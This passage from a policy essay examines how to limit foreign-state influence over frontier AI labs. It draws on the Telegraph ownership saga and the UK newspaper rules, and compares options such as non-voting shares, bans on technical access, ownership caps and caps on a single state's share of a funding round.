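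RedBird IMI had financed the repayment of the family's loans in return for an option to take ownership of the newspaper and its sister magazine, *The Spectator*. The British government opposed the takeover and passed a law against foreign state control of newspapers, which applied from 13 March 2024. RedBird IMI then gave up its plan to own the titles.

The initial ban was almost total, but the government planned an exception for sovereign wealth funds and similar investors. It first proposed a limit of 5 per cent, or 10 per cent for companies that earned most of their money outside newspapers. Newspaper groups wanted more freedom to raise capital, so the government raised the limit to 15 per cent, as its *Consultation on The Enterprise Act 2002* (2025) explains. Ministers argued that this was still below the level at which British merger law generally treats an investor as able to influence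 a company's policy.

The rules that followed are stricter than the percentage suggests:

- Non-voting shares count towards the limit, because their owner might still sway other shareholders.
- All funds from one state share a single 15 per cent allowance.
- A fund that directly acquires more than 5 per cent must notify the government and publish details within 14 days, or it loses the exception.
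- A stake below the limit is still illegal if it gives a foreign state the ability to influence the newspaper's policy "to any extent".

The UK government also capped the combined stake of all foreign states in a newspaper at 15 per cent. Without this cap, several states could each have bought 15 per cent and together owned most of a newspaper, a risk the government acknowledged but called remote. The cap and the duty to publish were due to take effect on 31 January 2026, according to the government's *Government response to the consultation on the draft Enterprise Act 2002* (2025).

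#### How the Telegraph sale ended

VideoWeek (2026) reported that RedBird tried again with a bid designed to fit the new rules, but withdrew after hostile coverage by the *Telegraph*'s own journalists. Some of that coverage concerned possible Chinese links, according to Press Gazette. The owner of the *Daily Mail* then agreed to pay £500 million for the paper, but competition and public interest investigations delayed its bid. The German publisher Axel Springer offered £575 million and was closing the purchase on 30 June 2026.

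RedBird IMI made a profit, according to *The National*'s *Daily Telegraph sold to Axel Springer in profitable RedBird IMI deal* (2026). *The National* belongs to IMI, the Emirati half of the consortium, so it had reason to present the deal favorably. Even so, the law apparently ended the investors' prospect of control without causing them to lose money. The *Telegraph* suffered more, because it spent about three years without a settled owner.

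A lab could not wait that long. The *Telegraph* cost £575 million and several rich buyers wanted it, whereas OpenAI's March round was for $122 billion. If a government banned a large investor in the middle of such a round, the lab might lose chips it had already reserved. Any limits should therefore be in place before a lab starts raising money.

#### What the newspaper rule would do at Anthropic

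Britain's 15 per cent limit would not affect MGX's holding in Anthropic. At the first day's closing price, 15 per cent of Anthropic's existing shares would cost about $194 billion, four times the size of MGX Fund I. MGX also probably holds less than the 5 per cent at which a fund must publish details. Because Anthropic is listed, the rule would not count MGX's small stake against Qatar's allowance.

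The ban on influence "to any extent" would matter much more. Under the British wording, a minister could treat Amodei's admission about soft power as evidence that the investment was illegal, even though MGX probably owns less than 3 per cent of Anthropic. A court might not agree, because the hope of future money is less definite than a right to influence policy.

Almost any large investor has some influence over a company that wants more money, so a strict reading of such a broad test would ban most state investment in labs, and a loose reading would let ministers approve friends and reject enemies. The test may work for newspapers because they are small and Britain is willing to do without most foreign state investment in them, but a country that wants this investment in its labs needs a narrower rule.

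### Which limits would work?

Seven possible limits affect different channels of influence:

| Limit | Votes | Technical access | Future funding | Hosting | Cost to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | Closed | Open | Open | Open | Slightly lower share price |
| Contractual ban on technical access | Open | Closed for the investor | Open | Open | Very low |
| Suspension of a state's votes | Closed | Open | Open | Open | Very low |
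| Publication of terms | Open, but visible | Open, but visible | Open, but visible | Open unless hosting deals are included | Less private bargaining |
| Ownership cap | Limited | Open | Slightly reduced | Open | Fewer possible buyers |
| Defence contractor rules | Closed if necessary | Closed for classified and controlled information | Partly checked | Mostly open | High |
| Cap on a state's share of each round | Open | Open | Reduced | Open | More expensive capital |

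#### Non-voting shares

A lab can sell a Gulf fund shares that carry a claim on profits but no votes, as Anthropic did with Amazon and Google. The fund may want a discount, but it should be small. The voting and non-voting shares of Alphabet, Google's parent, usually trade within a percent or two of each other.

Non-voting shares prevent a fund from joining a shareholder revolt, which is already unlikely to succeed at any of the labs. They don't prevent it from skipping the next funding round. A listed lab also can't make a fund accept non-voting shares when the fund buys on the stock market, as MGX could now do at Anthropic.

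#### A ban on technical access

An investment contract can limit the fund to ordinary financial information and ban technical briefings, visits to research teams and early access to unreleased models. The lab gives up very little by including these terms, because an investor can value Anthropic's shares without knowing how Claude works.

The ban is more useful now that CFIUS probably can no longer review an investment just because the investor gets a briefing on how a lab trains its models. A contract could close that gap without waiting for the law to change. It would not stop a spy on the lab's staff or protect weights running in an Emirati data centre. The ban should cover both the fund and any company with the same chairman. Otherwise G42 could receive, as a business partner, information that MGX had agreed not to ask for.

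#### Suspending a state's votes

In 2008, when sovereign funds were putting billions into American banks such as Citigroup and Merrill Lynch, the law professors Gilson and Milhaupt proposed a more general way to separate state money from votes. Their paper, *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Corporate Governance*, suggested suspending the votes on any American shares that a sovereign fund buys and restoring them when it sells. The fund would buy and sell at the normal price, so it would lose nothing if it were interested only in returns, but it would have less reason to buy if it wanted influence.

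A legal suspension of voting rights would cover shares bought on an exchange, unlike a special class of non-voting stock. Its proponents hoped it would also prevent a protectionist reaction against useful foreign capital, according to Columbia Law School's *Controlling Interests*.

Gilson and Milhaupt conceded that the rule would catch some harmless investors and miss some harmful ones. Norway's fund would lose votes that it uses openly to support better corporate governance. A ruler's private company might keep its votes because the state does not formally own it. MGX would be hard to classify because one of its founding partners, G42, has private American investors.

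Anthropic could get nearly the same result by offering its Class N shares, which generally gain votes on resale, to any state fund that invests privately. Suspending MGX's votes would change little while the founders control general votes, but it would matter more if they left and their special share lapsed. The drawback is that the remaining shareholders, including the founders, would gain power.

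#### Publishing the terms

A lab could publish how much each state-linked investor paid, which class of shares it received and whether it has a side letter. A useful disclosure would also list the lab's contracts with the same government for data centres and AI services. OpenAI's disclosure would reveal the most, because the company is still private and is dealing with Abu Dhabi in all these areas.

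Gilson and Milhaupt objected that transparency about a fund's holdings and strategy does not address the main fear, that the fund will use its position for political ends. That is true of a list of shareholdings, but publishing the terms of a deal goes further because employees, journalists and other investors can then look for favours granted around the time of the deal. Publication would still not reveal unwritten understandings. Another drawback is that the next investor can see what the last one got and ask for the same.

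#### Ownership caps

A cap on how much of a lab one state can own would stop that state from building up a large stake over several years. The cap would have to count all the state's funds together, as Britain's rule does, and include shares bought on the market.

Britain's 15 per cent cap is too high to restrict any known Gulf stake in a lab. A 5 per cent cap would allow all the likely holdings in Anthropic but stop a stake the size of PIF's in Uber from growing. But the size of a state's stake is a poor measure of how much a lab needs more money from that state. A fund could own less than 5 per cent of OpenAI and still provide most of the money in a small emergency round.

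#### The rules for defence contractors

American companies that handle classified information face much closer checks on foreign ownership. The government asks about foreign shareholders with 5 per cent or more, foreign directors, debts to foreigners, and any single foreign source that provides at least 5 per cent of revenue. These questions would reveal some of the dependence on customers and lenders that ordinary investment reviews miss.

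The remedies get stricter as the foreign owner's power over the company grows. For a small investor with no right to a board seat, the company's directors may only need to pass a resolution that keeps the investor away from classified and export-controlled information. If the investor has more power but doesn't control the company, the government can require cleared outside directors, a security committee and records of visits and communications with the foreign owner. If a foreign owner does control the company, the government can require the owner to hand its votes to American citizens with security clearances, though the owner keeps the profits.

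Applying these rules to a frontier lab would protect its research much better than an ordinary contract would. It would also be expensive, and many AI researchers are foreign citizens who could struggle to work under rules written for weapons makers. The rules protect secrets, so they would not stop a founder from changing how a model describes the UAE. A lighter version for labs could include the questions about debt and revenue, which are easy to answer, and reserve the stricter remedies for investors with real access.

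#### A cap on one state's share of a round

Limiting how much of each funding round can come from one state directly reduces the leverage that state gets from future funding. The imaginary cash-short lab wanted $20 billion and stood to lose $3 billion if an investor withdrew its $5 billion. If one state could provide only 10 per cent of the round, that investor could offer at most $2 billion. If the lab's loss fell in proportion, the investor's withdrawal would cost it $1.2 billion. With the same 20 per cent added chance of refusal, the largest concession worth making would drop from $600 million to $240 million.

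The lab has to raise the other $3 billion elsewhere, whether or not the state would ever have used its leverage. If this forces the lab to cut its share price by 1 per cent, existing owners lose about $180 million to make the lab less dependent. The loss would be larger in a bad market, when few other investors want to buy.

If the UAE group provided $4 billion of the first $11 billion in OpenAI's autumn round, a 10 per cent cap would have cut its share to $1.1 billion. A cap measured over a year might have had no effect, because the $122 billion raised in March would have made the Emirati share of the total small. The cap should therefore apply to each round, and sales a few months apart should count as one round so that a lab cannot avoid the cap by splitting a round.

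#### Hosting needs its own limit

None of the seven limits would stop a Gulf government from switching off a data centre on its territory. A lab would need a separate cap on the share of its computing in any one undemocratic country. Amodei has accepted that some data centres in such countries could help democracies compete with China, particularly if companies from democracies control them. He thinks they pose little risk unless they are very large. A cap of 10 per cent of a lab's total capacity would fit that view. It would let OpenAI use data centres in Abu Dhabi to serve customers but make it harder for the UAE to disrupt the whole company.

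#### Who should be able to waive a limit?

A lab can adopt most of these limits by itself, but it can also abandon them when it needs money. Amodei has warned that ordinary corporate governance is probably not enough for AI companies and has suggested that they publicly commit to not doing certain things. But such a commitment offers little protection against an investor's influence if the chief executive can cancel it.

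Anthropic could require its Trust's approval before it gives a state investor new rights or exceeds a cap. The trustees do not have to raise the next round of funding. OpenAI could give the same power to its foundation and notify the attorneys general of Delaware and California. SpaceX has no comparable check on Musk, so only the law could hold it to a limit he wanted to drop.
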